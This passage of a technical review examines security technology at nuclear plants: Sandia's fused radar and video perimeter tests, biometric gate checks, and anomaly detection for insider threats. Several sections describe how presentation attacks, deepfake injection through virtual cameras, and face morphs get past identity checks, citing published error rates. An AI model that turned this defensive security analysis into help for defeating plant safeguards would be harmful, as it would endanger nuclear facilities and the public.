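Waiting for more evidence also delays the alarm. A runner moving at 5 metres per second crosses a 10-metre strip in two seconds, and a radar that reports once a second supplies two or three hits in that time. *VMD fused radar* addresses this by estimating when the object will reach the inner fence and setting the time for a decision accordingly. Sandia's newer design also widens the strip to 40 metres, which gives the algorithm eight seconds. A buyer should ask for the delay before each alarm, both with all sensors working and with one switched off.

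### How much of it is machine learning

The developers have described DMA in different ways. The 2021 abstract of Russell's *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results* listed machine learning alongside multi-hypothesis tracking and Bayesian networks. In 2022 Evans and colleagues called DMA "deterministic", because it identifies and scores features of intruders' motion. Blemel writes that it began as a filter for nuisance alarms and "grew into" artificial intelligence. Russell's 2026 slides have AI in the title, but the methods they list are Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking.

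On this evidence, DMA is mainly statistical tracking. Engineers chose the features, such as speed and heading, while the background model comes from data. A trained classifier fits most clearly in the video analytics that supply some of the hits. Blemel's plans for the next phase include closer links with computer vision and algorithms that classify the target, so more of the system would be learned from data.

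This design needs few examples of real intrusions, which are scarce, and an engineer can inspect a rule about heading more easily than the internal numbers of a neural network. It can still suffer from distribution shift, because a background model built in a calm month may not fit a windy one. The buyer should find out which settings came from data, where the developers recorded those data, and who may change the settings after installation. Russell's 2025 plan calls for new baseline tests in its own trials after any change to the software.

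### Weather alarms disappear, but animals remain

Sandia has tested DMA in several places since 2015. The figures in the table come from Russell's *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (2023) and two other sets of Russell's slides. "Standard" means the Department of Energy's requirement for a two-fence perimeter.

| Test | Length of nuisance recording | Nuisance alarms after fusion | Detection of staged intruders |
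|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fence perimeter, 2015 | Six months | 1 | Above standard |
| Desert beyond the fence, reported 2021 | 28 hours | 0 | 140 of 140 |
| Single test zone, 2022 | 23.9 days | 20, all from wildlife | No misses |
| D.C. Cook plant, Lake Michigan, 2022 | 61 hours | 0 from weather and waves; above the limit for wildlife | Above standard, except for runners |
| Waterford plant, Louisiana, 2022 | 15 days | 0 from rain; fewer than 1 a day from birds | Above standard where the radar had line of sight |

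The strongest result on nuisance alarms is from 2015, when radar and video produced more than 150,000 of them between July and December and DMA forwarded only one. The result came from a conventional perimeter, where level, cleared ground between two fences already removes many causes of alarms.

The desert test was harder because the ground was rough and weedy, and rocks blocked part of the radar's view (Russell, 2021, *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video*). Testers crossed a 100-metre stretch at points about 3 metres apart, with 35 attempts for each of four movements: a slow walk, a run, a hands-and-knees crawl and a belly crawl. DMA detected every attempt, from which Russell calculates a probability of sensing of at least 92% for each movement at 95% confidence.

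During the 28-hour recording, the radar registered 15,388 nuisance alarms and the video 143,211, while DMA raised none. Russell called it premature to state a nuisance alarm rate. One camera or its tower seemed faulty and shook in the wind, and the data overwhelmed the analysis software. The LWRS Program (2022), the Department of Energy's research programme for existing reactors, also called the results preliminary. Even without these faults, 28 hours would be too short to show that DMA meets the NRC's goal of one nuisance alarm a day, because zero alarms in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.6 a day. The statement in Russell's 2026 slides that this test exceeds the Department of Energy's perimeter requirements is therefore convincing for detection but not for nuisance alarms.

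The huge raw alarm counts also make fusion look better than it is, because Sandia sets the sensors to be very sensitive and relies on DMA to remove the excess. As with vendors' percentages, the number of alarms that remain is more useful than the size of the reduction.

Most of the remaining alarms come from animals. Animals caused all 20 nuisance alarms in the single-zone test, which averaged 0.8 a day, just within the NRC's goal. Wildlife also pushed the D.C. Cook system over the limit. This is to be expected from the method, because rain and grass move at random, whereas a deer walking toward the fence moves as deliberately as a person. Motion alone may not distinguish deer from people, and a trained video classifier could help most with this problem. Until DMA has one, a site with many large animals will probably get poorer results than the desert tests suggest.

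### The simulated small reactor

Sandia next built a test layout for a small reactor, with sensors covering all directions. Russell's 2026 slides list 576 crossings: 408 straight across the perimeter, 120 at corners and 48 on diagonals. According to Russell, both detection and nuisance alarms were better than the Department of Energy requires. Russell's October 2023 slides gave a total of 732, including 192 diagonal crossings. A buyer should ask Sandia whether the other 156 crossings took place and, if so, how DMA performed.

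The programme also included two, three and four intruders approaching at once, which matters because one camera cannot turn to every alarm. Russell planned to add four cameras that combine visible and thermal images, and to ask plant operators and the NRC what coverage they wanted.

Over about 60 days, the radar at this layout produced some 10 million nuisance alarms. In 2023 Russell estimated that DMA would have raised no nuisance alarms in two parts of the recording that together contained about 1.6 million radar hits. That is about ten times as many hits as in the desert recording, but all come from one site and about two months of weather.

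To simulate belly crawls, the testers dragged a 30-centimetre aluminium ball across the ground. According to Russell's 2025 plan, the ball reflects less radar energy than a crawling person, so it is a demanding test for radar. But it lacks a person's shape and body heat, so it cannot show whether a thermal camera would recognise someone crawling. Tests of a system that depends on video also need real people crawling.

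### Plant pilots and water intakes

The two best-documented plant pilots exposed limits in the sensors. From the D.C. Cook pilot, held in near-freezing weather on the lakeshore, Russell concluded that detecting runners required a faster sensor. The Waterford result applies only where the radar had a clear view. Fusion can't detect an intruder that no sensor registered, so a site survey should map each sensor's coverage and count only the overlap as fused.

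Less is public about the pilot at Monticello, in Minnesota. Russell's 2025 plan cites a January 2024 report on it as evidence that DMA works in a two-fence perimeter, but gives no figures. Russell also announced ground pilots at Palo Verde and Braidwood in early 2023, but the 2025 plan cites pilot reports only from Monticello, Waterford and D.C. Cook.

The main unfinished case is detecting swimmers at a plant's cooling water intakes, which fence sensors don't cover. *Detecting Waterborne Threats* (Pickrell, 2025) describes a system that combines lidar and imagers, which work well on a swimmer lying flat at the surface, with sonar, which works better when most of the body is under water. Fusion suits this task because neither kind of sensor covers all of it. Sandia ran more than 230 swim tests in the 2024 financial year and chose the Crane plant in Pennsylvania for a pilot, but the intake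 results were still incomplete in September 2025. Russell excluded intakes from the list of environments in which DMA had improved detection and reduced nuisance alarms.

The lidar work includes sensors from Aeva, a Californian company. They measure the speed and direction of each point as well as its distance, so a tracker doesn't have to calculate speed from successive positions. That should help with fast intruders. In July 2025, Nuclear News' *Sandia and Aeva evaluate intrusion detection system* reported that Sandia had finished an initial evaluation and would next test the lidar at a reactor site, including at water intakes. Aeva says the sensors work in fog, rain and dust. Evans and colleagues list these conditions as weaknesses of lidar, so a buyer should ask for test results in each.

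### A direct comparison, with drones

Sandia's drone tests show how many intruders each sensor would detect alone, while the perimeter tests show only how well the whole system works. Across 95 flights, testers compared three radars with and without fused data from a passive radio receiver, which picks up signals from drones and their controllers. The figures come from Russell's 2026 slides.

| Radar | Drones detected, alone | Drones detected, fused | Nuisance alarms a day, alone | Nuisance alarms a day, fused |
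|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magos | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| EchoGuard | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| EchoShield | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

The receiver alone detected 25% of drones and raised no nuisance alarms. If it and a radar missed drones independently, and either could raise the alarm, the combined detection rates would be about 42%, 66% and 85%. The fused results are very close to these, so the second sensor accounts for most of the gain in detection. The algorithm helped by keeping this gain while removing at least 94% of the radar's nuisance alarms.

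The choice of sensor still mattered more than fusion. The best radar alone detected more drones than either of the other two radars did after fusion. Even the best combination missed about one in eight drones.

### What the 40% saving leaves out

Evans and colleagues estimate that a traditional perimeter for a small reactor costs about $4.5 million and a DMA perimeter $2.65 million, about 40% less. They took prices from a construction cost manual and the internet.

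| | Traditional | With DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Fences | Inner and outer, 3,280 m in total | Outer only, 1,920 m |
| Sensors | 34 microwave units | One central radar |
| Cameras | 17 fixed | Turning camera with visible and thermal imaging |
| Lights | 48 | None for detection |
| Trenches for power and data | Yes | None to the perimeter |
| Cleared strip | About 10 m wide | 40 m wide |

The cheaper design detects intruders with one radar, without fusion. The radar raises the alarm after DMA has filtered its hits, and the camera only shows the operator the cause. Adding the second detection sensor that fusion needs would therefore reduce the 40% saving, and Russell's later plan for four cameras would reduce it further. The best detection results came from fused radar and video, so they may not apply to this design. Evans and colleagues report that the radar design met the 90% detection goal in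 preliminary tests, with less than one nuisance alarm a day, but say they need longer recordings in other environments to reach a firm conclusion.

The wider strip also takes up more land. Around a square site with 400-metre sides, a 10-metre strip covers about 1.6 hectares and a 40-metre strip about 7. A construction estimate does not include the price of the extra 5.4 hectares, and an old plant with buildings or a car park near the fence may not have the room. According to Horowitz, removing the inner fence and the usual observation strip would require exemptions from NRC rules.

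The developers' other estimates vary. Russell and Stern, in *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics*, expect purchase and installation costs to fall by 50%. The 2026 slides suggest 50% to 75% for a fully wireless system, but mark the estimate with a question mark. A plant should replace all these figures with quotes for its own site that include the second sensor, and add the cost of any fences and lights its guards would still want.

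Relying on police or guards based off site could bring a larger saving, but they need time to arrive, and detection beyond the fence adds only a little. At 5 metres per second, an intruder detected 300 metres out reaches the fence in one minute, while the off-site forces that Evans and colleagues modelled took 30 to 60 minutes to arrive. Barriers and other delays have to provide almost all of that time.

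### One decision for every sensor

Complementary sensors are useful because they have different weaknesses. A camera facing the sun may lose a person whom the radar still tracks, and an adversary has to defeat both at once. If two sensors each respond to 95% of intruders and miss them independently, there is a 99.75% chance that at least one will respond to a given intruder.

Fusion then sends both sensors' hits through one algorithm:

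probability of sensing = probability that at least one sensor responds × probability that the algorithm accepts the track

If the algorithm accepts 97% of real tracks, the site senses about 96.8% of intruders. A third sensor of the same quality would raise that only to 97.0%. Once the sensors are good, the algorithm limits how many intruders the site senses. A wrong rule or a bad software update can also affect every sensor on the perimeter at once. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal such a fault, so the site has to test the complete chain as well. The NRC has asked for a vulnerability assessment of the algorithm to look for weaknesses that earlier tests had not revealed.

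The sensors may also share causes of failure. Heavy fog degrades both lidar and video, and a power cut can stop every sensor on the same mast. Fusion also depends on matching positions and times across sensors. If a camera shifts on its mount, its detections may no longer line up with the radar's, even though each device works normally.

Horowitz points out that a single act could disable the sensor on which the perimeter depends. Operators could treat the loss as an alarm, but they would not know where the intruder was. In a traditional perimeter, if one microwave link fails, the other zones keep working and operators know which stretch needs a guard. A site with one central radar should at least have a second means of assessment and a rehearsed plan for sending guards out when the radar fails.

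The most direct protection is a sensor whose signal bypasses the algorithm. If a plant keeps a microwave line that senses 90% of intruders and wires it straight to the alarm station, the share of intruders sensed in the example rises from 96.8% to 99.7%, provided the two systems miss people independently. Operators would still receive the microwave line's nuisance alarms, and the plant would have to keep much of the equipment whose removal produces the 40% saving.

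## Checking identity at the gate against fakes and deepfakes

Fence sensors don't detect an impostor who walks in through the gate with a stolen badge. At American plants, everyone entering the protected area passes through metal and explosives detectors, and card readers control access to the vital area around the reactor and control room, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, published by NEI, the US industry's trade body. A card reader establishes only that the card is valid, while a biometric reader also checks the person by comparing a face, fingerprint or hand with one recorded earlier.

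Biometric checks are not new to the nuclear industry. IFSEC Insider's undated trade article *Biometric access goes nuclear* describes a nuclear site with readers that check both cards and hand shape. Newer readers use neural networks to recognise faces, and similar software checks identity documents.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, treats vetting and entry separately. In vetting, software compares faces and documents during background checks, visitor processing and hiring, and a person makes the final decision. At the gate, software controls whether to let someone in, often with little human involvement. The report also says that AI should only support human judgement in this field, which is hard to reconcile with a turnstile that opens automatically. A site can reduce this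 conflict by following the report's recommendations for access control, which include regular audits, unannounced tests and staff who can step in at once.

### Enrolment, verification and identification

At enrolment, the site establishes who someone is and records a biometric trait, such as the face. Software converts the recording into a template, which is a list of numbers. For faces, the numbers come from a neural network that is trained on pictures of many people to give similar lists for pictures of the same person. At the gate, the reader makes a new template and scores its similarity to the stored one. A score at or above a set threshold counts as a match.

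Verification compares the person with one template, usually the one linked to the badge. Identification uses no badge and searches everyone on file. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the two error rates for one-to-one comparisons:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold.
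- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it.

Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. The scores are not probabilities, and their scale can change between software versions, so a site should repeat its tests after an update even if the threshold stays the same.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. NIST wrote the guidelines for online services, but they are a useful starting point for identity checks at a gate.

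Identification is the harder task, because a stranger must score low against every person on file. If the comparisons were independent,

chance that a stranger matches someone = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

where N is the number of people on file. With 1,200 staff and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 11%. With a stolen badge, the same stranger has to match one particular person, and the chance is 0.01%. A site that wants the convenience of entry without badges would need a false match rate of about 1 in 1.2 million to keep a stranger's chance down to 1 in 1,000.

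### Twenty-four wrongful rejections a day

Suppose a site uses biometric readers to verify 1,200 staff twice a day, with a false non-match rate of 1%. That produces 24 false rejections a day, or 8,760 a year. The guards, who may never meet a real impostor, will soon learn to treat a rejection as a fault in the reader.

This habit can undo most of the reader's benefit. The success rates of the reader and the guards multiply, as those of sensing and assessment do at the fence. If the reader rejects 99.99% of strangers but guards wave through one rejected person in ten, the site stops only about 90% of strangers. A reader with a tenth of the false matches would barely change that figure. Cutting the false non-match rate to 0.1% would leave two or three false rejections a day, few enough for guards to investigate each one. A stricter threshold falsely rejects more people, so it can make the gate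 less secure, as an oversensitive sensor can at the fence.

Someone rejected because of a cut finger or a poor enrolment photo will probably fail a second attempt too. If half of those rejected fail again, allowing a second attempt reduces 24 rejections a day to 12, whereas if failures were independent, it would reduce them to about one every four days. Extra attempts also give an impostor more chances. The terms "false reject rate" and "false accept rate" properly refer to a whole transaction, which may include several attempts, so a buyer should ask how many attempts each figure in a brochure is based on.

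Current products differ enormously in how often they wrongly reject people. In the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally, 16 vendors' systems matched smartphone selfies to identity documents. The test involved 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. One vendor, Paravision, reported a false non-match rate below 0.08%, which would mean fewer than two wrongful rejections a day at the example site. Three others had rates above 50%, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A fixed reader with good lighting should have an easier task than a phone, but a site can only find out how well one works by testing it on its own staff, including when they wear helmets and safety glasses.

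### Strangers, lookalikes and prepared fakes

Testers measure a false match rate by comparing ordinary pictures of different people, and the result depends on how they choose the pairs. In the Homeland Security test, impostors demographically similar to the target produced 11 times as many false matches on the median system. Seven of the 16 systems had acceptable false match rates against these impostors. NIST recommends pairing people of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity, which makes the test more demanding.

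The rate can also vary greatly between groups. In one example from NIST's search tests, East Asian women were about 200 times as likely as European women to match someone else on file. Some of that difference arose because the test database held over three times as many East Asian women, but most of it must have come from the algorithm. In another example the rate was at most three times that for European women. NIST's guidelines allow no group's error rate to exceed the overall rate by more than 25%. Baweja and colleagues would suspend a reader that shows disparities. A site should ask for results by group for security as well as fairness, because the average rate can be low even when one group of badge holders is much easier to impersonate.

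None of these figures applies to a prepared fake, such as a mask modelled on an employee. A more accurate matcher offers little protection, because it rejects people who don't look like the badge holder and a good fake should match. The biometric reader needs a separate test of whether the trait belongs to a live person in front of it.

For remote checks, the NIST guidelines require systems to accept fewer than 7% of such fakes. That limit is 700 times the limit for false matches between ordinary strangers, which is 1 in 10,000. A vendor who quotes only the false match rate has left out how often the system accepts fakes, which is the larger risk.

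### How laboratories test for fakes

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake or altered biometric trait. Presentation attack detection, which vendors often call liveness detection, may be passive, where software examines the picture, or active, where the user has to blink or turn their head. Some readers add infrared light or depth sensors.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to test detectors of biometric fakes and report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine users that it rejects as fakes. Making a detector stricter generally lowers the first rate but raises the second.

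NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of fakes and 21,000 of genuine faces. NIST named only the kinds of fake that several developers could already detect well. The table shows the best result for each of these kinds in attempts to impersonate someone, though no single algorithm achieved them all.

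| Kind of fake | Fakes missed, at 1% of genuine users rejected | Genuine users rejected, at 1% of fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or displayed photo | 0% | 0.01% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed, type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed, type 4 | 13% | 20% |

An average over all kinds of fake would hide the result in the last row, so a buyer should also ask for the worst result. Sample size matters too, because the silicone mask test used 207 images, and even a perfect score on that many is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of 1.4%. Combining the scores of four algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation, and many algorithms did better with video than with a single picture. A buyer could reasonably look for both features in a reader. NIST did not test active systems or special hardware,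 so a reader with a depth sensor may do better than these figures.

The Homeland Security tests are more recent and include active systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the minimum standard for catching fakes. It missed 1.7% of fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Of the six active systems, Idemia's missed 3.3% of fakes and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, while another missed no fakes but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

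At the example site, with 2,400 checks a day, a 4.8% error rate would add about 115 wrongful rejections a day to the matcher's 24. The Idemia system also took 23 seconds per person. At that speed, the site would need six lanes if 400 people arrived within half an hour at a shift change. Phone-based systems were not designed for turnstiles, but a buyer can make the same calculations for any reader.

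A test certificate covers only the configuration tested, which may be narrower than a brochure suggests. *CMC ATI PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026), from the American laboratory iBeta, covers one version of a face application on one iPhone model with one version of its operating system, tested over 11 days in April. It does not show how the software would perform in another vendor's door reader or after an update. The buyer should check that the certificate matches the exact hardware and software on offer, and ask how many fakes of each kind the laboratory tried. If none got through in 150 attempts, the true success rate for fakes could still be as high as 2%.

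### Injection attacks and where deepfakes fit

An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system behind it. For instance, software on a phone can pose as the camera and supply a prepared video. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, locates a presentation attack at the sensor and an injection attack between the sensor and the software that processes its signal. Carta edits the European and international standards on injection attacks and runs a laboratory that sells tests for them.

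A deepfake is a picture, video or voice that AI has generated or altered. An attacker can show it to a camera on a screen or inject it directly. Injection suits deepfakes better because there is no screen for a detector to spot. NIST's guidelines describe attackers combining injection with generative AI, and state that every form of remote identity check is vulnerable in some way, including live video calls with trained staff.

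The risk depends mainly on who controls the camera. Contractors who enrol from home use their own devices, as do visitors who send a passport photo or attend a video interview. At a guarded turnstile, the site owns the camera and the cable, and a guard would notice someone holding a tablet up to the reader. A deepfake is therefore a much smaller threat there than a mask or a borrowed badge. The cable and the server behind the reader still need tamper alarms, encryption and a way for the server to confirm that data came from the right reader. A later section covers false footage in the surveillance cameras.

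For remote checks, NIST requires controls to detect virtual cameras and altered devices, analysis of submitted media for signs of forgery, and protected communication channels. During a video call, staff should make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face. Detecting fakes at the sensor also helps, because an injected video still has to pass that check, but NIST says this does not stop every attack.

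Standards for testing defences against injection attacks are much newer than those for presentation attacks. The European specification CEN/TS 18099 (*Biometric data injection attack detection*) is the only one in operation, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. It excludes presentation attack testing, so a product used for remote enrolment needs both kinds of test. iBeta began offering tests against it in June 2026, as reported in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027, and ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft. A broader standard, ISO/IEC 19792 (ISO, 2025), covers the security evaluation of biometric systems but leaves out databases and communication channels,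 so the site's cyber security staff have to assess those separately.

### Documents and enrolment photos

If a site enrols an impostor under a false name, the gate reader will match the impostor to that name on every later visit. Checking documents at enrolment therefore matters as much as the reader, and automatic document checkers are the weakest of these technologies. The Homeland Security programme tested seven on driving licences and identity cards from Maryland and California, with forgeries from a government laboratory. Five accepted too many forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The product that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so it was more likely to accept a forgery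 than a genuine document.

NIST's guidelines allow these checkers to accept up to 10% of fake documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. That may be accurate enough for an online account with other safeguards, but not for the main evidence used to issue a badge at a nuclear site. If a document has a chip with a digital signature, as modern passports do, reading the chip is a stronger test than examining a picture of the page. Otherwise, a trained person should inspect the original with a magnifier and ultraviolet light, and the site should confirm it with the issuing authority where it can.

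The photo is another weak point, because someone can blend two people's faces into one picture, called a morph, that may match both of them. NIST's *FRVT MORPH* (2020) describes morphs as a serious concern for bodies that issue photo credentials. The agency still tests morph detectors, and it last updated the results in *FATE MORPH* in January 2026. A site can avoid most of the problem by refusing photos that applicants supply. If staff take the picture themselves, with the applicant and the original document in front of them, a morph or deepfake cannot easily enter the record. Remote checks can still screen out weak applications earlier, as long as nobody receives a badge based on those checks alone.

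### Choosing the combination at the gate

A badge, a PIN and a biometric each fail in a different way, so an intruder who steals a badge and watches an employee enter a PIN must still get past the face reader. Suppose a stranger has a stolen badge, three guesses at a four-digit PIN and one attempt at a reader with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. The chance of getting in is 0.0003 × 0.0001, or 3 in 100 million. If the intruder also knows the PIN and brings a fake that the reader accepts 7% of the time, the chance is 7 in 100. A site whose design basis threat includes a prepared adversary should plan with the second figure, although vendors are likely to quote the first. None of the three checks stops an employee who enters under their own name to do harm, a threat covered in the next section.

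Having a guard watch the reader gives the best protection against fakes for the least technical effort. When a site records a biometric trait in person, the NIST guidelines require the operator to check the face or fingers for unnatural materials, and a guard at the turnstile can do the same. Unattended readers suit inner doors, where people have already passed a guard. They need stronger detection of fakes and a camera that shows alarm station staff who is at the door.

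Templates can sit in a central database or on the badge itself. The site in the IFSEC Insider article kept them in an off-site central database that the readers consulted at each entry, so a thief who took a reader would get no one's data. A central database also lets the site cancel access at once and search for people enrolled twice. But every gate then depends on the network, and a single breach exposes templates, which staff cannot change the way they can change a PIN. An insider who can edit the database could also replace a template and get an impostor through without any fake. Storing templates on badges avoids the large database, but the site must sign each template digitally so that nobody can substitute another. A good compromise is to put a signed template on the badge and keep a list of cancelled badges at each gate, updated often enough for the gate to work through a short network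 failure.

Baweja and colleagues want backup methods in place before a site relies on a biometric reader. The backup has to be about as strong as the reader, because an impostor can deliberately fail the reader to reach it. If a rejected person only has to show a badge to a busy guard, the gate is only as secure as that badge check. A better procedure sends the person to a separate desk, where a guard who is not managing the queue compares their face with the photo in the site's own records, asks for the PIN and calls the person's supervisor. NIST requires people who compare faces to be assessed yearly and trained on relatives, twins and others who look alike.

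If each of the example site's 24 daily rejections takes three minutes, the desk needs a little over an hour of a guard's time a day. But if the readers fail completely at shift change, all 1,200 people may need the desk. The site should decide in advance how many people it can check by hand in an hour and which staff have to get in first. It should rehearse this, since a long queue at the gate puts guards under pressure to stop checking.

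## Looking for insiders in access and behaviour data

Insiders, who pass the gate checks under their own names, carried out or helped with virtually all the nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known, according to an earlier finding quoted in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025). The paper reports a survey of fifteen experts from US national laboratories, many of whom considered insider detection a high priority for AI. The experts also saw serious limits in current methods, which rely mainly on badge records and camera footage, and gave the 2014 sabotage of Doel 4, a Belgian reactor, as an example.

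There are too few known insiders to train a classifier that recognises them. Developers therefore use anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal activity. Most departures have innocent causes, such as a sick child or a swapped shift. A system's value therefore depends as much on how many innocent people it flags as on how many insiders it detects.

### Learning a site's routine

People who work in the same building settle into routines, and the site's equipment already records many of them. Badge readers log who opened which door and when, door switches log each opening, and motion sensors log movement in a room. The software collects these records for weeks or months and works out what is usual for each door, person and staff group.

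It can then compare new events with that baseline by time, place and sequence. If a technician has arrived between 6:40 and 7:20 on 200 working days, an entry at 23:00 stands out. So does the first use of a door on the other side of the building. Sequence covers the order in which someone passes through doors and the time between them. One simple way to score a path is to multiply the probabilities of its steps:

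P(path) = P(first door) × P(second door, given the first) × …

Suppose 60% of a person's visits start at the office, and half of those continue to the laboratory. That path has a probability of 0.3. Another path starts with a step seen in 5% of visits, and 2% of those continue to its second step, so its probability is 0.001. Every extra step lowers a path's probability, so the software should compare paths of the same length.

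Cheh (2019), in *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Cyber, Physical, and Socio-Technical Models*, built models of normal movement from a railway station's access records and checked new door events against them. The software was more likely to flag a malicious path the longer it continued, but by then the insider had also gone further.

Site staff have to decide how large a departure from normal patterns deserves attention. Williams, Abbott and Charlton (2020) describe two kinds of limit in *Phase I Closeout Report*, which covers the first trial at a Texas research reactor. A fixed limit might allow no more than five people a day into a sensitive area, while a relative limit might allow 5% more or fewer people than usual. The fixed limit is clearer, but they expect it to cause more false alarms.

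*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, a 2026 study of computer logs, describes insider activity as rare and intermittent, and shows that the period over which software adds up events affects what it can detect. A monthly total can hide one unusual night, while a nightly score can miss a change that builds up over months. Scoring over both periods covers more cases but gives the software two chances to flag each innocent person.

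Badge records also leave out anyone who follows a colleague through an open door. *Leveraging Physical Access Logs to Identify Tailgating* (Cheh, Thakore and colleagues, 2019) infers 3,999 such cases at one railway station in 17 months, nearly eight a day, from badge records that conflicted with the physical limits on people's movements. Other cases left no trace in the badge records, and finding them required additional sensors. Enforcing one badge per person at each door therefore improves both the baseline and access control.

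### Four data sets from a Texas research reactor

The most detailed publicly reported trial at a nuclear facility took place at the University of Texas at Austin, which runs a small research reactor. Sandia and the university connected commercial software to the building's badge readers, door switches and motion sensors, and staged several insider scenarios. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation for Critical Infrastructure* (Williams, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes four data sets from two tools.

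| Data set | Tool | Dates | Access records | Intrusion sensor records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | October 2019 to March 2020 | 13,653 | 694 |
| II | 1 | March to September 2020 | 18,986 | 923 |
| III | 1 | September 2020 to March 2022 | 74,922 | 4,211 |
| IV | 2 | March to September 2023 | 27,653 | 1,102 |

The researchers found clear routines in a building shared by reactor operators, professors and students, where they had expected irregular behaviour. Administrative and operations staff arrived within narrow time bands, while professors and students arrived at widely varying times. In the first data set, individual undergraduates kept more regular hours than undergraduates as a group, so a personal baseline could in principle be tighter than a group one.

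The staged scenarios fall into four classes. The researchers reported the results in words, without the number of attempts.

| Class of scenario | Tool 1, set I | Tool 1, set II | Tool 1, set III | Tool 2, set IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain unauthorised entry attempts | All caught | All caught | All caught | All caught |
| Misuse of valid credentials, first variant | Most caught | Most caught | Most caught | None caught |
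| Misuse of valid credentials, second variant | None caught | None caught | Most caught | Most caught |
| Early warning from motion sensors | Not tested | Most caught | Most caught | None caught |
| Surveillance-like behaviour | Hard to detect | Hard to detect | Hard to detect | None caught |

The perfect results in the first row are little evidence of machine learning's value, because an ordinary access control system also refuses a badge without the right permission. Williams and colleagues treat one of these tests as a check that the new tools match existing systems.

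Misuse of valid credentials is a better test, because the door reader accepts the badge and only the pattern of use can reveal the problem. Results for this kind of misuse depended on the tool, the period and the variant. A biometric check at the door deals with this threat more directly.

Surveillance-like behaviour was the hardest to detect, because an authorised person studying the security arrangements can produce much the same records as one doing their job. Motion sensors added little when several people were in the reactor bay, because the software could not tell who had caused which movement. Williams and colleagues suggested radiation badges that report their wearer's position, which would help match movements to people but would also mean tracking staff around the building.

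Williams and colleagues attribute Tool 1's better results in the third data set to learning, and expect Tool 2 to improve in the same way. The evidence for this is weak, because only one variant of one class clearly improved, and the way people used the building also changed over those years, which included the Covid-19 lockdown. Tool 2 also uses a different proprietary algorithm, so it may not improve as Tool 1 did. The researchers did not formally compare the tools, so the table is not a sound basis for ranking them.

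The staged tests were also few, and in 2020 the team had so little test data that its evaluation mainly checked whether the scenarios were suitable. *Deriving a Framework for Insider Risk Potential Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Heffington, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software caught every staged change in when operations staff used their badges, but had trouble with undergraduates, even though some of them kept regular hours.

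A power plant with fixed shifts may therefore suit this method better than a university. But its routines change during refuelling, when many contractors arrive and staff work unusual hours. The Texas team left the 2019 Christmas holiday out of its first analysis of access patterns, but a working system has to handle both holidays and refuelling.

The researchers expect a tool that learns from changing routines to flag fewer innocent people, but they give no false-flag rate. This is the largest gap in the results. Without a rate, a site cannot tell whether its security staff could follow up the flags.

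### Twenty false leads for one insider

Suppose a site has 2,000 staff, one of whom becomes a malicious insider during the year. The software assesses everyone once, has a 90% chance of flagging the insider, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it produces about 20 false leads (1,999 × 0.01) and 0.9 true ones.

chance that a flag is right = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags) = 0.9 ÷ 20.9 ≈ 4%

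A flagged person is therefore about 96% likely to be innocent, even though the software correctly clears 99% of innocent staff. If the site has one insider every ten years instead of every year, the chance that a flag is right falls to about 0.4%. Baweja and colleagues mention an algorithm that classified anomalies in a simulated research reactor with 99% accuracy, and warn that even an algorithm this accurate can fail when the event is rare. If an algorithm wrongly flagged 1% of innocent staff and missed 1% of insiders, fewer than 5% of its flags at the example site would be right.

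Weekly scoring makes the problem worse. If the software flags 1% of innocent staff each week, it produces about 1,040 false flags a year. At two hours each, following them up would take one person a full working year. If the errors were random, about 41% of innocent staff, or some 810 people, would be flagged at least once during the year. In practice, the software would probably flag people with irregular jobs repeatedly.

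The chance that a weekly flag is right depends on how long the insider's behaviour looks unusual. If it stands out in only one week, there are on average 0.9 true flags among about 1,040 a year, and the chance is less than 0.1%. If it stands out every week, the chance returns to 4%, because true flags multiply along with false ones. To keep weekly scoring down to 20 false leads a year, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one person in 5,200 each week.

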